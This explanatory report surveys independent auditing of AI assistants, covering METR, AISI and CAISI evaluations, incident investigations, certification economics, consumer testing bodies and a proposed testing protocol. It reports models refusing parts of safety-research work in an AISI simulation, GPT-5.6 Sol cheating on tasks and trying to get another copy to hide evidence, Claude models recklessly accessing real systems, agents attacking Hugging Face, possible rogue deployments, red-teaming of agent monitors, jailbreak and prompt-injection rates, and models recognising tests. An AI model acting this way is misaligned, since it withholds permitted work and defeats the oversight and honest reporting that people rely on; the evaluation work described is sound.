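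Companies' terms of service often forbid the probing that safety research requires, so a researcher who tries to break an assistant's safeguards without an invitation risks losing the account or facing a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosing flaws. Companies' own access programmes don't fully replace this protection, because the company chooses who gets in. A safe harbour could attract people who only pretend to do research, so its value depends on how well someone can distinguish them from real researchers.

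### The auditors and their money

METR, an American nonprofit, tests how much AI systems can do without human help and whether companies could lose control of them. METR says donations fund its work. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

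METR staff sometimes work inside the companies. In two three-week exercises in 2026, they tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their internal AI agents. A Redwood Research employee took part in the second. Both exercises found new weaknesses that no outsider could have found by asking a chatbot questions. But vendors have reason to be careful about whom they let in. Attackers stole an API key for public models from METR earlier in the year and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

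Apollo Research, in London, specialises in testing for "scheming", where a model pursues its own aims and hides this from the people using it. In December 2024 it published results from the same scheming tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. This shows that an auditor can compare rivals when it has similar access to each.

The UK's AISI works with some companies before they release a model. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests in which three Claude models, one of them a pre-release snapshot, worked as research assistants at an AI company in a simulation. AISI looked for attempts to sabotage safety research and found none, but two of the models often refused parts of the work. AISI had built the simulation to look real, and the models could not reliably distinguish ordinary tasks in it from genuine use. They could still recognise the safety scenarios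 as tests when asked, so the absence of sabotage is only moderately reassuring. AISI collaborated with Anthropic on this work and did not test any other company's models.

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes standards for audits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, told Fortune (2026) that AVERI is a think tank and is not trying to win large companies as customers. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from current and former employees of leading AI companies. Another funder is the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business that could profit if audits became common.

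### What METR saw of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer restrictions), and the model's raw written reasoning. It also supplied a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating.

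| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores. OpenAI had shared those scores, so METR relied partly on the vendor's figures for its main conclusion, even with inside access.

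METR took no fee, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Both sides understood informally that this approval was to check for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR rightly tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

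METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the model's misbehaviour and shared internal incidents. The incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model behaves better or just hides its misbehaviour better requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

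Some bad news still reaches the public under these arrangements. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using non-public material and wrote in May that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

### Investigations after an incident

Inside records matter most when something has already gone wrong. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident.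 It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Preparing for an outside investigator exposed an incident that Anthropic's own search had missed. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

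The agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. It runs for eight weeks at first. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but both sides must agree to any extension.

An agreement can limit what investigators examine even if nobody vetoes their findings. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Redwood Research investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded how extensive the security breach was, how well the safeguards worked and how good OpenAI's own investigation was. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI with company data would have wanted those questions answered too. Redwood took no payment and did not see OpenAI's separate report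 before publication. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

### Why auditors seldom compare rivals

METR lists 15 reports on individual models or small groups of models since March 2023. It wrote 12 of them in partnership with developers, all on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models, whose weights anyone can download. Only two reports cover OpenAI and Anthropic models together.

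In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR study their most capable internal models in the same month. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol.

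The companies did have other protections. Any company could leave without the public knowing, so readers can't tell whether a fifth one started and withdrew. Companies could have their non-public information removed or made anonymous, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the removal mattered greatly to its conclusions. METR says it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

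METR attributes this restraint to its need for good working relationships with the companies. That is reasonable, but it disadvantages outsiders who have to choose between the four companies. Refusing fees removes one pressure on an auditor, and experiments on auditors' pay suggest that this is worth doing. But a company that controls access can still withhold it next time.

Even an auditor free to publish a ranking would struggle to make it fair. Companies release models on different dates and share different records. If one company shares its incident reports and another does not, the more open company may look worse.

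### American tests of Chinese models

A government can compare companies' models without partnering with all of the companies, especially when it can download one side's models. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports results from 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other agencies.

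When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This last measure concerns factual reliability, but the published findings include no similar measure for falsehoods that suit the US government.

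The obvious objection is that CAISI's parent department wants American companies to win. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is also the industry's main contact in the US government for testing. MeriTalk points out that CAISI left out Grok, an American model that has produced misinformation and hateful language. Comparing DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic models therefore does not show that American models in general are safer.

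CAISI's next major test of DeepSeek was easier to check. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on nine benchmarks it had chosen before seeing the results. It used the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out a setup error.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
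| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning, partly private) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
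| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The combined score comes from a method for marking school exams, which treats models as students and tasks as questions. Model *i* has an ability θ*ᵢ* and task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the model's chance of solving the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*)))

CAISI converts the models' abilities to Arena's scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, a model with Opus 4.6's score should succeed about 76% of the time, and one with GPT-5.5's score about 93%. But the combined score, which weights the five fields equally, doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience.

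CAISI concluded from its wider set of tests that V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. The lag was about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI also found that V4 cost less to run than the closest American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 its cost comparison had favoured an American model. Publishing a result that favours a Chinese company is some evidence against simple bias, although the government still decides which companies to investigate.

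CAISI ran V4 itself on cloud computers rather than testing DeepSeek's consumer app, and the nine benchmarks measure capability, not how often a chatbot misinforms people. CAISI's finding about Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is more useful to ordinary users. CAISI reports that the model was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic, so a bilingual user could get a franker answer by switching languages.

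In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. K3 could not use any of 41 known software flaws to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models could with about 20.

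The testers turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Customers get the American models with safeguards on, so the tests show which model could do the most damage without restrictions, but not whether an attacker would get more help from those models or from K3, a weaker Chinese model that tries to help.

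### The Dutch test of voting advice

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), ran a test closer to what voters do. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, it compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that match users' opinions to parties' positions. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, whatever the user had asked. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%.

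If the test voters had been spread evenly over 15 parties, these two would have come first only about 13% of the time. Several other parties rarely appeared even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025). One of them was D66, which went on to win the most votes. Voting tools are not perfectly neutral either, since their advice depends on which issues they include, but that could hardly explain why a party so seldom came up for voters who fully agreed with it.

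According to International IDEA, an organisation that supports democracy, the authority called the chatbots clearly but not deliberately biased. It did not try to find the best one. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority told voters not to rely on any of them for voting advice. That advice was probably more useful than a ranking, because the two existing tools were a better alternative. The advice is little evidence of how the four chatbots handle other questions.

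### What laws and agreements require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the most specific commitments to outside testing. Companies can choose to sign it as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta refused. For the most powerful models, signatories promise to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified ones. They also promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators who test and publish responsibly, a limited form of the protection that Longpre and colleagues want. The full results go to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only summaries.

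American state laws require less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summarise how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to hire any. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident, so a chatbot that misstates a tax rule is far outside its scope. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is also mainly about severe risks. In a Lawfare interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the weaknesses of both laws and the difficulty of making tests proof against deception, which they call the "Volkswagen problem".

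A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to an October Lawfare analysis. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Consumers cannot use unpublished results, though the government might still persuade a company to fix a problem before launch.

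Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It includes a promise of outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that Google and Meta did not sign. A company that tested one model and kept the results private could plausibly claim to have kept this promise.

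None of these laws or agreements requires anyone to publish error rates that would let a consumer compare assistants. Support for more auditing has grown, and Full Fact cites a BBC interview in which the chief executive of Microsoft AI described broad agreement that companies should give independent auditors access to their systems. The auditors would report to outside parties such as regulators, academics and other experts, and what customers learned would depend on what those parties could publish.

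## Who pays the tester: theory, an audit experiment and consumer-testing bodies

Outside auditors of AI companies usually need those companies' permission to do their work. Buyers of bonds, electrical goods and cars have long relied on testers with similar or closer ties to sellers, and economists have studied how such ties affect what testers report.

### Why sellers do not simply publish the truth

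In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can fail when only the sellers know how good their products are. Suppose half of all AI assistants are accurate and worth £200 a year to a small business, while the other half are worth £100. A business that cannot tell them apart will pay no more than £150, the average. If an accurate assistant costs £170 a year to provide, its maker loses money and leaves the market, so only the poor assistants remain, and they sell for £100.

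The makers of good products could prevent this by proving their quality. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that nearly all sellers will do so if proof costs nothing. Dranove and Jin (2010) call this result "unraveling" in their research review, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. For example, four vendors might have error rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The best one publishes its rate. Buyers then expect the other three to average 23%, so the vendor at 10% gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 30%, so the vendor at 20% also publishes. The last vendor can stay silent, but buyers will infer that its error rate is the highest.

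Unravelling depends on strong assumptions, several of which don't hold in the market for assistants. It requires quality to be a single property that everyone measures in the same way, whereas an AI vendor can choose among dozens of benchmarks. It also requires buyers to treat silence as bad news, but few customers know which results a vendor has withheld. A law could force vendors to publish every result, though it might also lead them to run fewer tests. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that would study side effects less if it had to disclose all its findings.

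### What a paid certifier will reveal

An independent certifier can test every product by the same method, and sellers often pay for the testing. American fire insurers set up the forerunner of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical fittings for a fee. However, *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a certifier without competitors may profit most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

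For example, suppose 100 products have values spread evenly between £0 and £100, and only the sellers know each product's value. If the certifier gives every product the same certificate, buyers will pay £50 for a certified product, the average value. They will assume the worst of any product without a certificate, so every seller will pay up to £50 for one, and the certifier can earn £5,000. If the certificate instead states each product's exact value, the certifier's most profitable fee is £25, and only sellers with products worth more than £50 pay it. The others sell uncertified for £25, the average value of the worse half. The certifier then earns £1,250, a quarter of what it can earn by giving every product the same certificate.

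Real certifiers reveal some information, but *Coarse Grades* notes that those awarding pass-or-fail labels, such as Underwriters Laboratories, typically keep the exact test results confidential. A pass is enough for a kettle, because the buyer mainly wants to avoid an electric shock, but it would not help much in choosing between assistants that all make mistakes. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that producers have no reason to bribe a certifier for a certificate that everybody receives, but such a certificate also gives them no reason to improve.

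Some of the theory is encouraging. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found that a certifier raises quality when sellers can choose how good to make their products, though by less than if buyers knew everything. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

### How choosing among raters inflates ratings

When raters compete, a seller can collect several ratings and publish only the best. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that this inflates published ratings even when every rater is honest. It misleads buyers who take a published rating at face value.

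Suppose an assistant deserves a score of 70, but honest testers use different questions and are each equally likely to give it 65, 70 or 75. The vendor commissions two tests and publishes only the higher score. That score is 75 in five of the nine equally likely pairs of results, 70 in three and 65 in one, so the vendor publishes 72.2 on average. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a product that is harder to judge, where testers give 50, 70 or 90.

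| Tests commissioned | Average published score if testers give 65, 70 or 75 | Average published score if testers give 50, 70 or 90 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 72.2 | 78.9 |
| 3 | 73.3 | 83.3 |

In the first case, an assistant that deserves 72 and whose maker commissions and publishes a single test will look slightly worse on average than one that deserves 70 and whose maker publishes the best of three. The gain from shopping for a high score is four times as large when the testers' scores are four times as far apart. Skreta and Veldkamp drew the same conclusion about complex financial products, and assistants are at least as hard to rate consistently.

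Choosing among existing benchmarks has a similar effect. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, looked much closer to the leading American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report than on CAISI's. A tester can avoid this by choosing its benchmarks before it sees the results, as CAISI did.

Concern for its reputation does not always keep a tester honest, because its reputation among sellers may matter more than its reputation among buyers. Dranove and Jin cite research on American garages that test exhaust emissions, which can attract customers by being known for easy passes. Many local authorities therefore send in anonymous cars to test the garages. Disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. Experiments have found that people discount biased advice too little, while advisers who have disclosed a bias may feel free to exaggerate more.

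### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Between 2009 and 2011, researchers and the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

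The trial covered 473 factories. About half went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
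- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also checked some factories that had chosen their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of airborne-particle readings as above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of readings in a narrow band just under the limit, where the engineers found 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed the factory to be within the limit.

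The four changes cut these false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the new terms.

Average emissions from factories under the new system also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network whose members ran the trial, gives the fall as 28%. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because almost all the cuts came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator rarely ordered a factory slightly over the limit to close, but usually took severe action against one at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore seem to have changed behaviour where a serious penalty was likely.

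Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat extended the reforms across the state, using software to assign the auditors.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since auditors could have kept the money or passed it back to their clients. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors.

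METR refuses fees from AI companies, which goes further than the central fund did, but the companies still choose whether to let METR in. In Gujarat, factories and auditors could not choose each other. The regulator could also cut off a factory's electricity, and nobody has comparable power over an AI vendor that turns an auditor away. Reliability is also harder to measure than pollution, because two experts may disagree about whether an answer misleads, while two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings from the same chimney. Random rechecking would be the easiest part to apply to AI. A second team could re-mark a random fifth of the answers without the first team knowing which ones.

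### Testers that go shopping

Consumer-testing bodies avoid the problem of access by buying products in shops. The American nonprofit Consumer Reports published its first issue in May 1936, with tests of milk, breakfast cereals, soap and stockings. According to Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing*, staff and "secret shoppers" now pay full price for everything the organisation rates. It accepts no free samples or advertising. Members and donors provide most of its money. It expects to spend more than $30 million a year on testing, rating and reviewing over 10,000 products and services.

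Laboratory tests cannot show how a washing machine will hold up after five years, so Consumer Reports also invites about 3 million members a year to report on the products they own. Similar surveys could work well for AI assistants, because members can find errors that a tester might never think to look for. For example, a member might follow an assistant's tax advice and later receive a penalty notice.

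Consumer Reports gets some money from industry. For decades it banned companies from mentioning its ratings in advertisements, but Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024) reports that brands such as LG now pay to advertise its recommendations. In an early price list, YGS, which handles the licences, asked $7,500 per model for six months' use on a maker's own website and unpaid social media. Consumer Reports also collects a fee from the car-buying service TrueCar when members buy through it, and sells test data to manufacturers.

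Companies can license the mark only for products that Consumer Reports has already recommended, so the fee does not buy the rating, but it does give the organisation a reason to recommend more products. Consumer Reports (2021) promised to withdraw a recommendation if a product becomes unsafe or underperforms. Keeping that promise for an assistant would require constant retesting, because the assistant could change at any time after it was licensed.

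The German parliament founded Stiftung Warentest in 1964. It has a publicly funded endowment, carries no advertising and sells hundreds of thousands of magazines and online subscriptions. Like Consumer Reports, it buys products anonymously, but it pays outside laboratories to test them to its specifications. It publishes the criteria and their weights with the results, and manufacturers can pay for a licence to print its verdict on their packaging.

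Manufacturers also have a formal say in its work. Six of the 18 members of its advisory council represent industry, six represent consumers and six are independent experts. The council can suggest topics and veto planned projects. This has some advantages, since engineers who know a product can spot a badly designed test before it does damage. Industry members would need allies to outvote the rest of the council.

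Which? belongs to a British charity, the Consumers' Association, and gets its money mainly from subscriptions. It too licenses its endorsements to manufacturers. The charity's *Annual Report and Financial Statements of the Consumers’ Association* (2025) covers its finances, governance and staff pay, so outsiders can look for conflicts of interest. Which? could test chatbots in 2025 without asking anyone's permission because it already had the money and the experts.

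### Crash tests and the cars they changed

Dranove and Jin mention a common belief that good reviews in Consumer Reports helped Japanese carmakers break into the American market in the 1970s. The evidence that crash tests changed cars is stronger. Euro NCAP, whose members include European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, published its first results in February 1997. The Rover 100 got one star out of four for protecting adults. Its sales collapsed, and Rover stopped making it within about a year, although the design was already 17 years old. Carmakers had complained that no car could earn four stars, but the Volvo S40 did that July.

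In the United States, car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Insurers pay less when crashes injure fewer people, so they have a financial interest in finding out which cars are safe. An insurer that covered businesses against AI mistakes would have a similar interest in accurate tests of assistants, though only for the kinds of loss it insured.

The IIHS has also checked its ratings against real accidents. In a 2011 study, it found that drivers of cars with its best side-impact rating were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars with the worst rating. Testers of assistants would need similar evidence, for example that people who used the top-rated assistant for their tax returns made fewer mistakes.

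Carmakers also learned to build for the test. In 2012 the IIHS began crashing the driver's front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars in response, which made them safer for drivers. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one protected the passenger equally well. The institute then added a passenger-side test to its ratings. A vendor could likewise improve an assistant only on the subjects in a well-known test, which is a good reason to keep changing the subjects.

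### When good testers get it wrong

An independent tester can still make technical mistakes. In early 2007 Consumer Reports told parents that only two of the 12 infant car seats it had tested were worth buying. It had meant to simulate side crashes at 38 mph, but Claims Journal's *Even Consumer Reports Fallible As Retraction on Car Seats Shows* (2007) reports that the actual speeds were close to 70 mph. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the seats took more than three times the intended impact energy.

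Consumer Reports withdrew the report within weeks and reviewed its tests. The mistake had frightened many parents, but the quick withdrawal limited how long the false ranking could influence them. Consumer Reports' *New test methodology for evaluating infant child car seats* (2014) describes a redesigned frontal test, with a more realistic car seat bench and a surface representing the seat in front, and gives ratings for 34 infant seats.

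Stiftung Warentest was slower to correct its 2020 rating of a smoke detector as "poor". It withdrew the rating years later, after it emerged that unsuitable test conditions had disadvantaged the product. By then the manufacturer had lost sales. Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026), a trade commentary, reports that a Frankfurt appeal court has held the foundation liable in principle for the consequences. A correction to a test of AI assistants would have to come much faster to be useful, since the tested version might be gone within months.

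### The cars that recognised their test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a product can pass an official test and fail on the road. American regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed, published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these conditions from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and turned them down in normal driving.

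Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving ordinary cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned the work. In 2014 the researchers reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In September 2015 it admitted what it had done and said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

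Repeating the laboratory test would not have exposed the fraud, because the cars would have passed every time. Two years later the European Union began requiring road tests as well. Testers of assistants can copy the researchers' method by asking the same thing once as a neat exam question and once as a hurried customer might type it. If an assistant is much more accurate on the exam version, it may be detecting the test. The hurried version may also be harder to understand, so testers would need to compare the gap with other assistants' gaps.

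The analogy is limited because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat. A model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the company intending it, and the company may not know this has happened.

### What carries over to assistants

Much of the consumer bodies' method works well for testing AI assistants. A tester can buy a subscription as an ordinary customer, refuse money from vendors, publish its marking rules and withdraw results that turn out to be wrong. Subscriptions would be cheap, so the main expense would be writing questions and paying people who can recognise a wrong answer.

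The greatest difference is how long a result stays true. Cars of a given model year have the same structure as the one the tester crashed, so a rating can guide buyers for years, but a vendor can change an assistant overnight for every customer. A car also behaves in much the same way in each crash of the same kind, whereas an assistant may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. Finally, an AI vendor receives every question a tester asks, while testing a washing machine doesn't reveal the test to its maker.

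### A protocol and its size

A consumer body could deal with most of these differences by testing often, through ordinary accounts, with questions that it keeps replacing. How many questions would it need? Suppose it wants to compare six assistants and to detect a gap between error rates of 10% and 15%. It puts the same questions to all of them. For two assistants, the number of questions is roughly

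*n* = 7.84 × (*d* − *g*²) ÷ *g*²

where *g* is the gap between the error rates and *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two gets wrong. If both fail on 5% of the questions, one alone fails on another 5% and the other alone on another 10%, so *d* is 15%. The formula gives about 460 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Six assistants make 15 pairs, however, and each pair is another chance of a false alarm. Keeping the overall risk at 5% raises the constant from 7.84 to about 14.3 and the number of questions to about 840. A set of 1,000 leaves room to discard faulty ones.

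Markers' time is better spent on new questions than on asking every question several times. On the websites that Wang and colleagues tested, two runs of the same question disagreed about 5% of the time. If an assistant with a 10% error rate has the same rate of disagreement, asking 900 questions once gives a standard error of 1.0 percentage points. Asking 300 questions three times takes the same amount of marking and gives about 1.6. A sensible compromise is to ask all 1,000 questions once and 100 of them four more times, which makes 1,400 answers per assistant. Spreading the repeats over the testing period would also help to show whether a vendor had changed the product partway through.

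A single account that asks 1,400 unrelated questions in a week doesn't look like a normal customer's. The consumer body could instead recruit 140 members for each assistant and have each ask ten questions from their own account. This would bring in a normal mix of locations and saved conversations. Half of the members could switch off memory to test whether personal history affects accuracy. The results should give the date, country, price tier and whatever model name the product displayed.

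Before each quarterly round, the tester would retire half of the questions at random and write 500 new ones. It would publish the retired questions with the answers and marks so outsiders could check the work. Shortly before publication, vendors could see their assistants' errors on those questions and point out mistakes, but they could not approve or block the results. If an assistant improved a lot on the old questions but not on the new ones, its vendor might have trained it on the old ones.

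Quarterly rounds would miss changes between rounds, so the tester could also put 200 questions to each assistant in each of the other eight months. A check of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 20%, but it would usually miss a rise from 10% to 13%.

The table shows the estimated work for a year, assuming one hour to write and verify each question and ten minutes to mark each answer.

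| Task | Amount | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing questions | 1,000 at the start, then 500 for each of three later rounds | 2,500 |
| Marking four full rounds | 33,600 answers | 5,600 |
| Marking a random fifth again | 6,720 answers | 1,120 |
| Marking the monthly checks | 9,600 answers | 1,600 |
| Total | | 10,820 |

This would take six or seven people working full-time. At £40 an hour, it would cost about £430,000 a year, roughly 2% of what Consumer Reports spends on testing, rating and reviewing. Long answers with many claims would take more than ten minutes each to mark, and testing free and paid versions separately would nearly double the marking. Using models to mark the easy answers could reduce the cost, if people regularly rechecked a random sample of those marks.

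Even this many questions would not be enough to rank all six assistants. If four of them had error rates between 9% and 11%, the tester should report those four as tied. Separate rankings for law, health and money would each need about as many questions as the whole test.

Someone also has to pay for the testing, even though readers can easily share the results for free. Ratings are also hard to sell directly to consumers because, as Dranove and Jin point out, people can judge a restaurant by the queue outside instead of buying the guide. Popularity can mislead people choosing an assistant, as ChatGPT's low place in Which?'s test showed. Subscriptions to an existing consumer body would spread the cost over many products, and a public endowment like Stiftung Warentest's would not depend on sales. A levy on vendors could also work if it went into a central fund, as in Gujarat, and the vendors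 had no say in who did the testing.

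## How vendors contest unfavourable results

Vendors often respond to a bad result by criticising the test, as several did after the midterm studies. Some of these criticisms are right. The table lists the most common ones, with a check that would settle each.

| Objection | When it is sound | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong product or version | The tester draws conclusions about a product it did not test | Put the same questions to the product the vendor names |
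| API instead of the app | The app adds search or instructions that change the answers | Ask a random sample of the questions both ways on the same day |
| Unrepresentative or leading questions | The tester presents the result as an everyday error rate | Score ordinary and leading questions separately, or use a random sample of real ones |
| Too few questions | The gap between products is within the margin of error | Calculate the confidence interval and add questions if it is too wide |
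| Wrong answer key | A better source contradicts the key | Have an outside expert re-mark the disputed answers without knowing which product gave them |
| Fixed since | The change goes beyond the failures the tester published | Put new questions of the same kind to the new version |
| The tester has an interest | The interest could have influenced the questions or the marking | Have someone without that interest choose new questions and re-mark a random sample of answers |

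A vendor's objection to a test can be true but make little difference to the results. Meta disputed the 2024 test of voting questions, in which testers rated more than half of the five models' answers inaccurate, because the testers had used an API. A Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" (Burke, 2024, *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate*). But the API and website scores that Wang and colleagues compared differed by only a few points on average. The gap could be much larger if the app searched the web and the model alone did not, so Meta's objection needed testing by putting the same questions to the Meta AI app.

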